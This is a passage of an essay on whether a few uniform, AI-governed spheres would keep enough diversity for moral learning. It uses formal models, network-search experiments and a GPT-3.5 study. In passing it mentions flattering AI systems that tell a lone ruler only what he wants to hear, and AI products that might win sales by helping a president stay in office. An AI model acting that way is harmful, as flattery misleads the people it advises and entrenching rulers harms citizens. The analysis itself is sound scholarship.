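The first model concerns rare people whom the essay calls bodhisattvas, who are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. They compete for distant resources in space with "rivals", who want incompatible things, while most people care little about those resources. If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. Suppose that each powerholder has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The expected share with N powerholders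 is then

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The second factor is the chance of having at least one person of either type. Adding powerholders helps until that chance is close to 1.

The second model concerns goods that everyone values a little. Each person values a unit spent on her private goal at 1 and a unit spent on the shared good at m. If all N people move one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains mN, so the deal is worthwhile only if N ≥ 1/m. Forethought guesses that m could be anything from one in a million to 1, with each order of magnitude in that range equally likely.

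The table applies both models, with p and q at one in 10,000, which is the essay's own example.

| Powerholders | Expected share of value, first model | Chance that the shared good is worth funding, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% |

Three uniform spheres do better than one uniform world on both models, but their results are much closer to that world's than to those of a world with thousands of independent powerholders. The first result depends heavily on how rare bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's estimates range from one person in a million to one in four. If a quarter of people were bodhisattvas and another quarter rivals, three powerholders would achieve 44 per cent, almost as much as a million would.

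Of Forethought's arguments, the one about reflection is the most favourable to spheres. A lone dictator, or a small group with one ideology, might hear only from yes-men and flattering AI systems. Forethought thinks most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from the first ten to a hundred powerholders, or from replacing one ideologically uniform group with several. So two or three uniform spheres might gain something important that one uniform world would lack, but only if their rulers talk to each other.

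Powerholders might also champion rare values by using AI to develop the best version of a view and persuade others of it. The essay suggests that having more powerholders helps here, up to about 10,000. Beyond that, someone will probably have told their AI systems to search every known value system for insights, making individual champions unnecessary. People without power could be champions too, but they might lack access to the most capable AI and fear offending those who had it. In a uniform sphere, everyone outside the ruling group would be in this position.

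Having fewer powerholders is better in one model, where a single person could destroy most of the future's value and each extra powerholder raises the chance of including someone who would. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, and when it adds such people to the first model, the best number of powerholders falls only to about 10,000.

The author admits that these results depend heavily on guesses, and leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. Small groups that seize power would also tend to have similar backgrounds, so three real rulers would probably be less diverse than three people picked at random. For both reasons, the table may make uniform spheres look better than they are.

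### What one society can learn for another

Even if the spheres communicated, some kinds of moral change might not spread between them. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, Stefan Torges considers why estimates of the long reflection's length have fallen from MacAskill's 10,000 years in 2018 to perhaps weeks or months. People now expect AI to speed up reflection just as it speeds up research. Torges thinks this expectation conflates two processes, which he calls learning and becoming.

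Learning means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and AI can make it very fast. Becoming means changing what you value and how you decide. Suppose an AI system simulates a man's future and tells him that he would give up his wish for revenge if he became a more whole person. He still wants revenge. In Torges's view, the report is one more thing for him to consider, and his values change only if he goes through the experiences that would change them, which happens on the timescale of a human life. The man could hand his decisions to the AI, but he would first have to decide whether it should follow his present values or those of his simulated future self. After thousands of years of simulated reflection, that self might want a world the man would find alien.

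Uniform spheres could share factual findings more easily than changes in moral outlook. If one sphere discovers that long prison sentences increase reoffending, the other can use the finding the next day. But if people in the first sphere spend fifty years arguing their way out of a desire for revenge, people in the second receive only a description of the result. To change in the same way, they would need to have a similar argument themselves, which their rulers don't allow.

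The barrier isn't absolute. Torges says that AI systems can help people change the way friends, teachers and artists do, and foreigners presumably can too. A novel from another sphere might move a reader more than statistics would. But the reader would need to be able to get the novel, talk about it and act differently afterwards, all of which are forms of dissent.

Torges also gives a reason to worry about rulers who reflect quickly on everyone's behalf. A ruler who hands control to an AI system that predicts what he would eventually value has at least chosen to do so, but his subjects would have to live with the values of someone else's future self.

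### Whether reflection converges

How much diversity matters to moral reflection depends partly on how far people's views would converge if they reflected well. If almost everyone who reflected well would reach the same correct view and act on it, even a global dictator might do so, as Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise*. Uniformity within spheres would then do little lasting damage to moral learning, but having more than one sphere would also help little. If people wouldn't converge, two or three uniform spheres would end up with two or three views, and most of humanity might have reached different ones through its own reflection. Separate spheres are most useful between these extremes, where some attempts at reflection succeed and others fail. But having many attempts also helps in that case, and spheres with free residents would make far more of them.

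Forethought is sceptical that people's moral views will converge. People today seem to agree about a lot, partly because things like health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, and partly because people have done little reflecting so far. With more reflection, their views could diverge, just as two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. AI advisers might not prevent this, because people could choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

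Moral realists, who think moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, should take disagreement between spheres as a sign that at least one is wrong. Agreement would be evidence that both are right, but only if they reached their views independently. Suppose each sphere has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If they reason independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. If both took the answer from the same training data, the chance is still 70 per cent. If each sphere's rulers picked the answer that suited them, agreement between the spheres is not evidence that the answer is right, even if billions of people repeat it.

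When the spheres disagree, a realist can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. She has to examine the reasons behind each view and how well they have stood up to criticism. A view that nobody in its own sphere was free to criticize has not been tested much. Realists also have to consider whether a sphere would be motivated to seek the moral truth and act on it. Forethought suggests that the true moral view might strike most people as alien, so that a sphere could discover it and ignore it, or avoid looking for it.

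Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Many of them think two spheres can differ without either being mistaken, since people with different starting points may reasonably end up with different values. But the subjectivist version that Forethought discusses gives less support to separate spheres, each with its own morality, than this suggests. On that version, what matters is what each person would endorse after reflecting in a way she accepts, and people inside one sphere would reach different answers too. A sphere's official values would then be right for only some of its residents, even if another sphere had different values.

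Anti-realists can still recognise mistakes, such as a policy that rests on false beliefs or a rule that fails to solve the problem it was meant for. Kitcher's account of progress works this way. People who live under a rule are often best placed to notice such a failure, so the case for letting them object doesn't depend on moral realism.

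## Formal models: when separate experiments find better answers

If nobody knows which values would survive good reflection, it seems safer for humanity to make several attempts than one. Mathematical models can help estimate how much safer, and when people whose attempt failed can learn from a successful one. Economists and philosophers built most of these models to study scientists or federal governments, so applying them to AI spheres takes some care.

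### How many attempts, and how independent

Suppose that each of k spheres has a chance p of adopting good values, and that each chooses independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table sets p at 20 per cent. Its third column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the spheres. This would happen if, for example, they had an even chance of all taking their values from one source, such as the same training data, and otherwise chose independently. The last column is for terrible values and extends the earlier example, in which each power had a 10 per cent risk, to more spheres.

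| Spheres | At least one good, independent | At least one good, correlated | At least one terrible, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 27% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% | 88% |

Going from one uniform world to three spheres more than doubles the chance that good values exist somewhere. A world with twenty independent communities would do much better still. But if those communities all relied on the same AI systems, and their values were correlated as in the third column, they would do no better than four independent ones. A border that kept two spheres independent could therefore help more than having many communities that think alike. Whether borders keep AI spheres independent is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how similar models from different countries are.

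The expected share of spheres with good values is 20 per cent in every row. A person born into a random sphere has the same one-in-five chance of living under good values whether there is one sphere or twenty. Extra attempts improve the average only if their results spread. Suppose that, when at least one sphere is good, each of the others copies it with probability s. The expected share of good spheres becomes

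p + s × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − p].

With three spheres, the expected share is 27 per cent if s is a quarter and 49 per cent if copying is certain. This gain also requires good values to spread more easily than bad ones. If all three spheres adopted the values of the one with the strongest army, and military strength were unrelated to values, the expected share would return to 20 per cent.

### When copying comes too early

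Some models of collective search suggest that spheres should not share everything immediately, because groups that copy each other early can all settle on the same mediocre answer.

Suppose a government has to choose between strong and weak job protection, and between low and generous unemployment benefits. The numbers, which are made up, show how well each combination works.

| | Low benefits | Generous benefits |
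|---|---|---|
| **Strong job protection** | 5 | 4 |
| **Weak job protection** | 2 | 7 |

A government with strong protection and low benefits scores 5. Changing either law alone lowers the score, so if the government tries one reform at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never reach 7. Modellers call such a position a local peak. A government that starts from a random combination and searches this way has an even chance of ending at 7.

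Two governments now start at random. If each searches alone until it settles, and the less successful one then copies the other, both reach 7 with a probability of 75 per cent. If they compare scores from the beginning, the probability falls to about 63 per cent, because a government that would have reached 7 alone sometimes copies one that is stuck at 5. With three governments, the probabilities are 88 and 69 per cent. With twenty, both probabilities exceed 99 per cent, because at least one government almost certainly starts at 7.

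The political scientists David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a much larger version in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). A hundred agents each held a solution with twenty yes-or-no parts, and the value of each part depended on several others. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that beat its own, and otherwise tried changing one part. When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then stalled. When the agents stood in a line and saw only their immediate neighbours, the group improved slowly but finished with a better solution. The trade-off disappeared for simple problems with a single peak.

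This supports partial connectivity, in which groups work mostly apart but sometimes see one another's results. However, the line contained a hundred searchers, and good solutions still travelled from one end to the other. Three sealed spheres would have neither that many searchers nor a way to share solutions.

### When evidence misleads everyone at once

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in models where agents share evidence instead of solutions. One of his examples is the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and saw no bacteria, probably because he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the old hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about thirty years later and eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that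 it was right. Zollman suggests that researchers might have corrected the mistake sooner if fewer of them had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

In his 2007 model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They don't know whether the new one's success rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment she currently thinks is better, then sees her own results and those of her contacts. The doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so only those who use the new one produce useful evidence.

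Suppose the new treatment cures only 480 patients in one batch. A result this bad or worse happens about one time in ten. By Bayes's rule, a doctor who sees this batch should multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by

(0.501/0.499)⁴⁸⁰⁻⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

This batch alone would turn any doctor who was between 50 and 54 per cent confident in the new treatment back to the old one. If all the doctors see the batch, they may all switch, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor sees only two colleagues' results, somebody will probably keep using the new treatment and eventually persuade the others.

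Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) conclude, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, that fewer connections help only when learning is hard, with few researchers, small samples and options that are nearly equally good. They reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, comparing a ring, where everyone has two contacts, with a fully connected group. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and the ring had no advantage at 52.5 per cent or above. In a group of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, the ring always settled on the better treatment and the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20. Two earlier experiments with human subjects had found some evidence of a similar benefit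 from fewer connections.

AI spheres only partly meet these conditions. There would be few of them, and it can be hard to tell which of two moral outlooks is better. But hundreds of millions of people would live under each sphere's policies, so the samples would be enormous. Having only two or three spheres also leaves little room to arrange them in a helpful network. Two spheres either share their results or don't. With three, a ring is the same as a fully connected group, because each member is linked to the other two. Three spheres could still form a chain or share less often, but a large choice of networks exists only among the cities, churches and universities inside the spheres, and only if these are free to differ.

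Isolation can prevent premature agreement, but it also keeps people from seeing good evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a group can instead require more data before it accepts a theory, or include people who keep testing the less popular option. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents who often tried the option they thought worse did better when they all shared their results with one another, though this effect too disappeared when the better option was easy to identify. A sphere that let minorities live by values most people rejected would have many such explorers, whereas a uniform sphere would have none.

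Zollman's 2010 model gives another reason to worry about uniform spheres. He found that stubborn agents, who start with very strong beliefs, can preserve variety just as poor communication does. But when agents were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that variety is valuable only if it is transient, lasting long enough for agents to test the options before they settle on the best one. A power that wrote its doctrine into its AI systems and also censored foreign news would combine stubbornness with poor communication, the pairing that worked badly in the model. Goldstone et al. (2023), who modelled communities divided into modules, similarly conclude that useful beliefs spread best with intermediate amounts of exploration, and that it is best to combine influences that have opposite effects.

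Rulers may not report their results honestly. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) took a model like Zollman's and added biased agents who tried to win the others over to their own view. In this version, better-connected groups were more successful. If governments publish propaganda about how well their societies work, people probably need more foreign contacts to find out the truth.

### Whether one society can use another's findings

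Everyone in these models agrees on what counts as success, but two spheres with different values might not. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus took up this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where height stands for justice. We can predict fairly well what a small reform would do, but we are mostly guessing about societies very unlike our own. A group that searches alone knows only its own neighbourhood, and may climb a low hill without realising there are higher ones.

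Which societies count as neighbours depends on what Gaus calls a perspective, which includes the features of a society that a group notices, how the group evaluates them, and which societies it regards as similar. To a socialist, a country of worker-owned firms may seem close to one with state-owned factories, since neither has capitalists. A libertarian may think it closer to ordinary capitalism, because the workers own property and trade freely. The two would try different reforms first, so one might find an improvement where the other was stuck. Gaus builds on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individuals.

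To hand a problem over in this way, people must understand each other's results. Suppose one sphere pays welfare benefits to the heads of households and reports that household incomes have risen by a tenth. Reformers in another sphere want to know how much wives can spend without asking permission. Officials in the first sphere never recorded this, because they treat the household as a unit. Even if they had, they might regard a wife's dependence on her husband as a success. Gaus calls the general problem the fundamental diversity dilemma. As perspectives become more different, people search more widely but find it harder to use what others discover.

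A crude formula, which is not Gaus's own, illustrates the dilemma. Let d be the distance between two perspectives, from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance that the other sphere explores new ground is d, and the chance that its findings are usable is 1 − d. The chance of a finding that is both new and usable is then

d(1 − d),

which is highest when d is a half and falls to zero when the spheres have nothing in common. This is awkward for the compensation claim. The survey figures implied that countries would have to move about two to three times as far apart to replace the variety that uniformity removed. If Gaus is right, moving that far could cost them much of their ability to learn from one another.

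Diversity within a sphere eases the dilemma by supplying interpreters. A religious minority can explain to its secular neighbours what a religious sphere has discovered, and someone who has changed her mind can often explain both views. Findings can pass between very different groups through a series of people who each understand the next. Uniform spheres would have no such people, so each would have to understand the other directly, however different they were.

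Gaus himself favours an open society, where people with different ideals live together under moral rules that each can accept for her own reasons. He objects to organising a whole society around one ideal, because that society will sometimes pass up a clear improvement nearby to pursue a distant goal that nobody understands well. The people who would have benefited from the improvement live with the injustice in the meantime. This is the tyranny in his title, and they still suffer it even if another society is pursuing a different ideal.

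### Governments that wait for their neighbours

The discussion so far has assumed that each society is willing to experiment. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis expected this of American states, writing in 1932 that one brave state could act as a "laboratory" for untested policies while the others stayed safe from any failure. His remark has been very influential, as *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) notes, and it seems to apply to spheres as well.

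Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, gave an early reason to doubt that separate states will experiment much. A politician who wants to stay in office may prefer to free-ride, letting another state take the risk and then copying whatever works. If every politician does this, few states experiment.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) describes a further problem. In its model, two governments each choose a type of policy and decide whether to pay k to develop it. Development succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Each government then either keeps its own policy or adopts the other's.

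Suppose that p is 0.5 and k is 0.3. A government on its own gains 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2, by trying. But if an identical neighbour is already trying, a second attempt helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. To the government that pays for it, the second attempt is worth

p(1 − p) − k = 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05,

so it prefers to wait. The two governments together would do better if both tried, because each would gain 0.25 from the second attempt, which costs only 0.3 in total.

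Differences between the governments make waiting less attractive. If the neighbour's policy suits a government badly, so that copying it costs c, the second attempt is worth

p(1 − p) + p²c − k.

The extra term is the chance that both attempts succeed, multiplied by the cost a government avoids by having its own successful policy. With the same values for p and k, trying becomes worthwhile when c is more than 0.2.

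Each government therefore has a reason to make its own policy hard to copy, since this forces its neighbour to experiment too. Callander and Harstad found that governments will do this even if they have to choose policies they like less. The more alike the two governments are, the further apart they push their experiments. Moving each experiment towards the other government's preferences would be more efficient, because both could then use the result.

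The same model applies to independent countries, so it is directly relevant to spheres. Callander and Harstad find that some difference in preferences helps, because it reduces free-riding. But in their model, governments may adopt very different policies to avoid helping each other. An observer who saw only that the two societies differed greatly might mistake this for a healthy variety of experiments.

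AGI could reduce this problem. If it lowered the cost of a trial below 0.25 in the example, each government would experiment whatever its neighbour did, and would have no reason to make copying difficult. Rivals might also have other motives for experimenting, such as prestige, but the same motives might lead them to keep successful policies secret.

Callander and Harstad propose a central government that lets districts experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. Each district then wants its own policy to win, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose something the others could accept. The central government can be quite weak. In Stanford GSB's (2015) account of the research, Callander describes a "clumsy central government" that can't dictate much but can nudge the states in the same direction. But some districts may end up with a policy they like less than their own.

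The United States and China have no government above them to run such a contest. Competition to supply other countries might partly replace it, since both powers want foreign governments to adopt their AI systems, and a system designed only for American or Chinese conditions would be harder to sell. But the buyers would be governments, so a system that helped a president stay in office might win even if her citizens hated it.

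Cai and Treisman point out that a single central government can also run many experiments by trying different policies in different regions. A sphere whose rulers wanted to learn could run hundreds of local trials, which would make it less uniform, at least while they lasted. Its rulers would still choose what to try and which results to act on, so they could easily avoid any experiment that might show they should have less power.

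Callander and Harstad also mention a simulation, published in 2000 by Ken Kollman, John Miller and Scott Page, in which separate searches outperformed a centralised one on moderately complex problems. This is some evidence for letting regions search independently, within a sphere as much as between spheres.

### Cultural drift and the number of rivals

Societies can learn by examining evidence and copying what works, but sometimes a culture that works badly declines and another replaces it. Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that this process once kept human cultures reasonably healthy but no longer does.

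Hanson separates practices that can vary inside one culture from norms that its members have to share. A company can try a new accounting method while its competitors keep the old one, and the market will quickly show which is better. But the effects of a norm about marriage or the status of parents depend on most people following it, so natural selection among such norms can happen only between whole cultures. A few centuries ago there were enormous numbers of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed the ones with harmful norms. Since then, trade and mass communication have merged most of them into a few very large cultures. These are rich and peaceful enough to survive serious mistakes, and their norms change quickly. He thinks the changes are now close to random drift, and that very low birth rates are the clearest sign of it.

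Hanson's argument contains a better case for uniformity than any of the earlier models. Some experiments require a community whose members mostly live by the same rules. For example, neither one couple nor a country where everyone follows a different marriage custom can show what a strict divorce law does to a society. But the community could be a town or a religious order, and Hanson's argument requires a great many such communities.

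Two or three spheres would provide very little selection. Suppose each sphere's norms have a 30 per cent chance of becoming seriously harmful in any century, independently of the others. At the end of the century, any sphere with harmful norms copies a healthy one, if one is left. With three spheres, the chance that all of them fail in the same century is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten centuries is about 24 per cent. With two spheres, the ten-century chance is about 61 per cent, and with twenty it is practically zero. A single sphere would almost certainly fail in that time, so three are much safer than one, but a 24 per cent chance of losing every healthy culture is still very high.

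Even these figures hold only if a failing sphere changes. In Hanson's account of the past, bad norms disappeared because the people who held them died out or lost their land. A sphere with AGI could feed and defend a shrinking population, and under defence dominance no neighbour could conquer it. For centuries, its rulers could keep norms that would have ruined a medieval village. This would spare people much suffering, but it would also remove the pressure Hanson thinks is necessary.

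A more basic objection to relying on this kind of selection is that it rewards survival instead of moral worth. Slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years. Someone who wants humanity to discover better values can't assume that the fastest-growing cultures have them. Hanson is mostly concerned with whether a culture can last, so his argument bears on insurance much more than on moral learning.

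He expects small, insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to eventually replace the surrounding culture if nothing else changes. Both groups developed within larger societies that let them run their own schools. A sphere that insisted on uniformity would have closed those schools and so removed the most likely source of a replacement for its own culture.

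## Laboratory experiments: groups that are partly cut off from one another

Real people might be more adventurous than the agents in models of collective search, or less willing to learn from others. Researchers can test this by giving groups of volunteers the same problem and controlling who sees whose answers. Several of these experiments suggest that groups find better answers when their members are partly cut off from one another, although one large experiment found the opposite.

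### Two lines of discovery

Derex and Boyd ran the experiment that most resembles a world of separate spheres in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each of 72 rounds, a player combined three ingredients and saw how well the result worked. Players with higher total scores earned more money.

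Unknown to the players, the six starting ingredients belonged to two types. The best combination within either type scored 48, while a mixture of the two types could score at most 28. The best combination within the first type also produced a new ingredient, A1, which allowed better remedies and led to A2 and then A3. The other type led in the same way to B1, B2 and B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get any further.

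In twelve of the groups, every player could see everyone else's remedies after each round. Derex and Boyd split each of the other twelve groups into three pairs, and for the first 36 rounds players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three rounds before going back to their own.

| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
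|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the arrangement had made no difference, a gap of seven groups to none would arise by chance in only about one in 200 experiments.

The connected groups failed because their members learned from each other so readily. When one player discovered A1, the others saw its higher score. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two rounds. Soon the whole group was working on line A. By the time they had A3, anyone who wanted B3 would have had to return to remedies scoring 48 or less and work up again, losing money in the meantime. On average, these groups found their best remedy after 35 rounds and then stopped improving.

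The pairs behaved in much the same way, and each tended to stay on one line. But because the three pairs started separately, some took line A while others took line B. A visitor who knew how to make A3 could then meet a pair that had B3, and either side could combine the two. The partly connected groups scored lower during the first half of the game and higher by the end.

In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same line. This is about what chance would produce, since three pairs choosing between two lines at random will all agree a quarter of the time. Two pairs would agree half the time, so two spheres are a much weaker safeguard than three. Shared habits make agreement more likely. Players found A3 more often than B3, possibly because they liked to group warm-coloured ingredients. If each pair had a 70 per cent chance of taking line A, three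 pairs would all agree 37 per cent of the time, and two pairs 58 per cent.

In the remaining two groups, the pairs pursued different lines, but contact came too soon. Visitors brought a more rewarding remedy to pairs that were behind, and those pairs abandoned their own line before completing it.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for relying on diversity between spheres. The pairs were fairly uniform inside but differed from each other, and they did better than a single connected group. But copying had made the connected group uniform too, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of several uniform spheres with a single uniform world. It supports the claim that several spheres are better than a single uniform world, but doesn't test whether they would do as well as a connected world that had stayed diverse.

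A defender of spheres can reply that nobody forced the connected groups to become uniform. If free contact destroys variety by itself, one diverse world may not be stable. This reply is good where people want the same thing and can see who has the most of it, as in the game, but it is less convincing about values. A Catholic and an atheist who are neighbours don't adopt each other's beliefs because one of them is richer, and the surveys showed no general fall in disagreement within countries.

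### When better-connected groups win

Whether separation helps depends on the problem. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and showed them how their own and their neighbours' guesses scored. Players tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different guess would have scored just as well. Groups connected in local cliques did better on a problem that rewarded broad exploration, while groups with more long-distance links did better when less exploration was needed, because spreading a good answer quickly then carried little risk.

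Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea on 180 data scientists. In each of eight trials, two groups competed on the same problem. Each group had ten people in seven of the trials and twenty in the other. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, which allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. In one group, everyone could see the four best models found by anyone. In the other, each person had a place in an imaginary ring and saw only the models of their four nearest neighbours.

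After the first of 15 rounds, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the rings, because 64 per cent of members had copied the best one available. By the end, the ring had found the better model in all eight trials. Its best model was 20 per cent better on average, and in four trials it was the best possible model, which no fully connected group found. People in both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but those in the rings were more spread out, so their groups tried 36 per cent more models.

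Members of the ring could always see some of their neighbours, and a good model could spread all the way round, so the ring's advantage didn't depend on a border. Scholars in one country who mostly read their own colleagues' work might get the same benefit.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported the contrary result in 2012. In 256 web-based games, groups of 16 people searched a desert map for oil over 15 rounds. Groups did better when information travelled through them quickly, even though Mason and Watts had designed the maps to reward exploration. People who shared their results also did better on average than people who searched alone.

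Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to differences between the tasks. On the desert map, a player could try any point at any time, so one lucky guess could rescue a group that had settled on a poor oil field. In the remedy game, a player who had long followed one line of remedies gained nothing by jumping to an unfamiliar one. Brackbill and Centola's data scientists could explore only by adding or removing a variable, and the software returned them to their old model whenever a change made it worse.

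Societies usually reform step by step, with each law building on earlier ones, so the remedy game seems the better comparison. That could change if AGI made it easy to plan and carry out wholesale reforms. Spheres would then gain less from being sealed off from one another.

How much separation helps also depends on what people do when they meet. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks were better when agents mostly copied each other, but dense ones were better when agents combined their perspectives to find solutions that none would have reached alone. Groups could get most of both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. Spheres could therefore need less separation if their citizens argue and work together than if their governments only copy each other's finished policies.

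### Constant, occasional and no contact

None of the pairs in the remedy game stayed isolated until the end, so the game can't show directly what permanent separation does. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) included people who never had contact. Players in groups of three each had 17 rounds to look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Some saw the other two players' routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

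In a second set of trials, players could also reload their own best earlier route with one click. Those results are in the last column below.

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when players could reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

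Without the reload button, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. The difference was statistically significant once Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for factors such as map difficulty and player skill. The smaller difference between occasional contact and none was not significant.

Isolation worsened the average player's results. Across all players and rounds, the typical route's excess over the shortest route was roughly 40 per cent larger with no contact than with occasional contact. Someone in an isolated group was about as likely to find the best route as someone in a group with occasional contact, but the other players never heard of it and kept their poor ones. AI spheres with no contact between them would have the same problem.

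Occasional contact helped even the players who were ahead. They improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes after a period apart, although nobody had a better route to copy. They apparently picked up good sections from routes that were worse overall. A free society might likewise learn something about caring for the elderly from a much less free one.

The reload button, which let players return to their best route at any time, removed most of the differences between the arrangements. Players who had it tried fewer new routes, so separation produced less variety. This is a small warning for societies run with AI, because a government with perfect records of what worked before might also experiment less.

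Permanent isolation should be more harmful when the best answer combines parts that different groups discover. One person can find the shortest route alone, but a pair that stayed on line A could never have made a remedy that needed B3. *The Foundations of the Human Cultural Niche* (2015), an earlier experiment by Derex and Boyd, found that people in groups made more complex artefacts than people who worked alone for the same time. Partly connected groups also progressed faster than fully connected groups of the same size.

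Evidence from outside the laboratory is less certain but supports the same conclusion. The BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people in Congo, use 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knows all of them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that their loosely connected camps help preserve this knowledge, while extreme fragmentation would cause groups to lose it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* adds that groups with too few links fail to combine their discoveries. A large sphere with AI archives would be unlikely to lose its own knowledge, but it could still miss combinations that depend on knowledge from other spheres.

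Some institutions combine in this way. For example, one society's legal aid might make another's jury trials fairer. But if one sphere requires a religion and another forbids it, there may be nothing to combine, and the question is whether either will drop its rule.

### Groups of language models

AI systems may come to do much of the searching themselves, so it matters whether they respond to separation as people do. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which six copies of GPT-3.5 played Little Alchemy 2. Players of this game combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The agents began with air, earth, fire and water, and had 200 steps to discover as many of the game's 720 items as they could.

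In one arrangement, every agent received a list of the combinations that all the others had tried. In the other, agents worked in three pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps. When the agents had to learn from the lists by themselves, they often failed to use what the others had found, and the two arrangements did equally well. The groups with visits discovered more on average over ten runs only after Nisioti and colleagues made copying automatic, so that an item one agent found appeared at once in its neighbours' collections.

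This is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5. If newer agents are better at copying each other, how they are connected should matter more than it did here. All six agents were the same model and differed only through chance and their histories in the game. Separation can therefore create some variety even among identical systems, though it can't produce an idea that none of them would ever have.

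### What changes when the players are governments

In all these experiments with people, the groups had at most twenty members and the tasks were short. The remedy game took about 36 minutes, and a pair that chose a poor line lost only a few euros. If a sphere spends forty years on a poor line before contact helps it, many of its residents will live with the consequences for most of their adult lives.

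Each person in a pair was also free to try anything. In a uniform sphere, one office would choose for everyone, as if one partner had to repeat the other's moves. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it would presumably do worse, because the same number of people would try fewer different things.

Derex and Boyd decided when visits happened, and hosts couldn't turn visitors away. Players could copy freely and earned more if they adopted a better remedy. Rulers, by contrast, might lose power by adopting a better constitution. To resemble a sphere, the game would need a leader in each pair who decided whether to admit visitors and who was paid for remaining leader, regardless of the remedy's score. Separation followed by contact would then help only if the leaders' interests happened to match their partners'.

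The most serious difference is that every player could see a score. No such number exists for a law on divorce or the treatment of animals, so people may copy what is popular instead of what is best, which could reverse the result. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), poorly connected groups did better when agents copied the most successful member, but well-connected groups did better when agents copied the most common solution. However, the problems in these simulations still had a true score.

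## Historical evidence: rival states, innovation and moral change

Experiments with a few dozen players can't show what happens when separate societies develop in their own ways for centuries. The only evidence for that is historical, and nobody controlled the conditions. People who argue for having several powers rather than one most often cite Europe, which never again had a single ruler after Rome fell and later produced the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions.

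### Hume's argument

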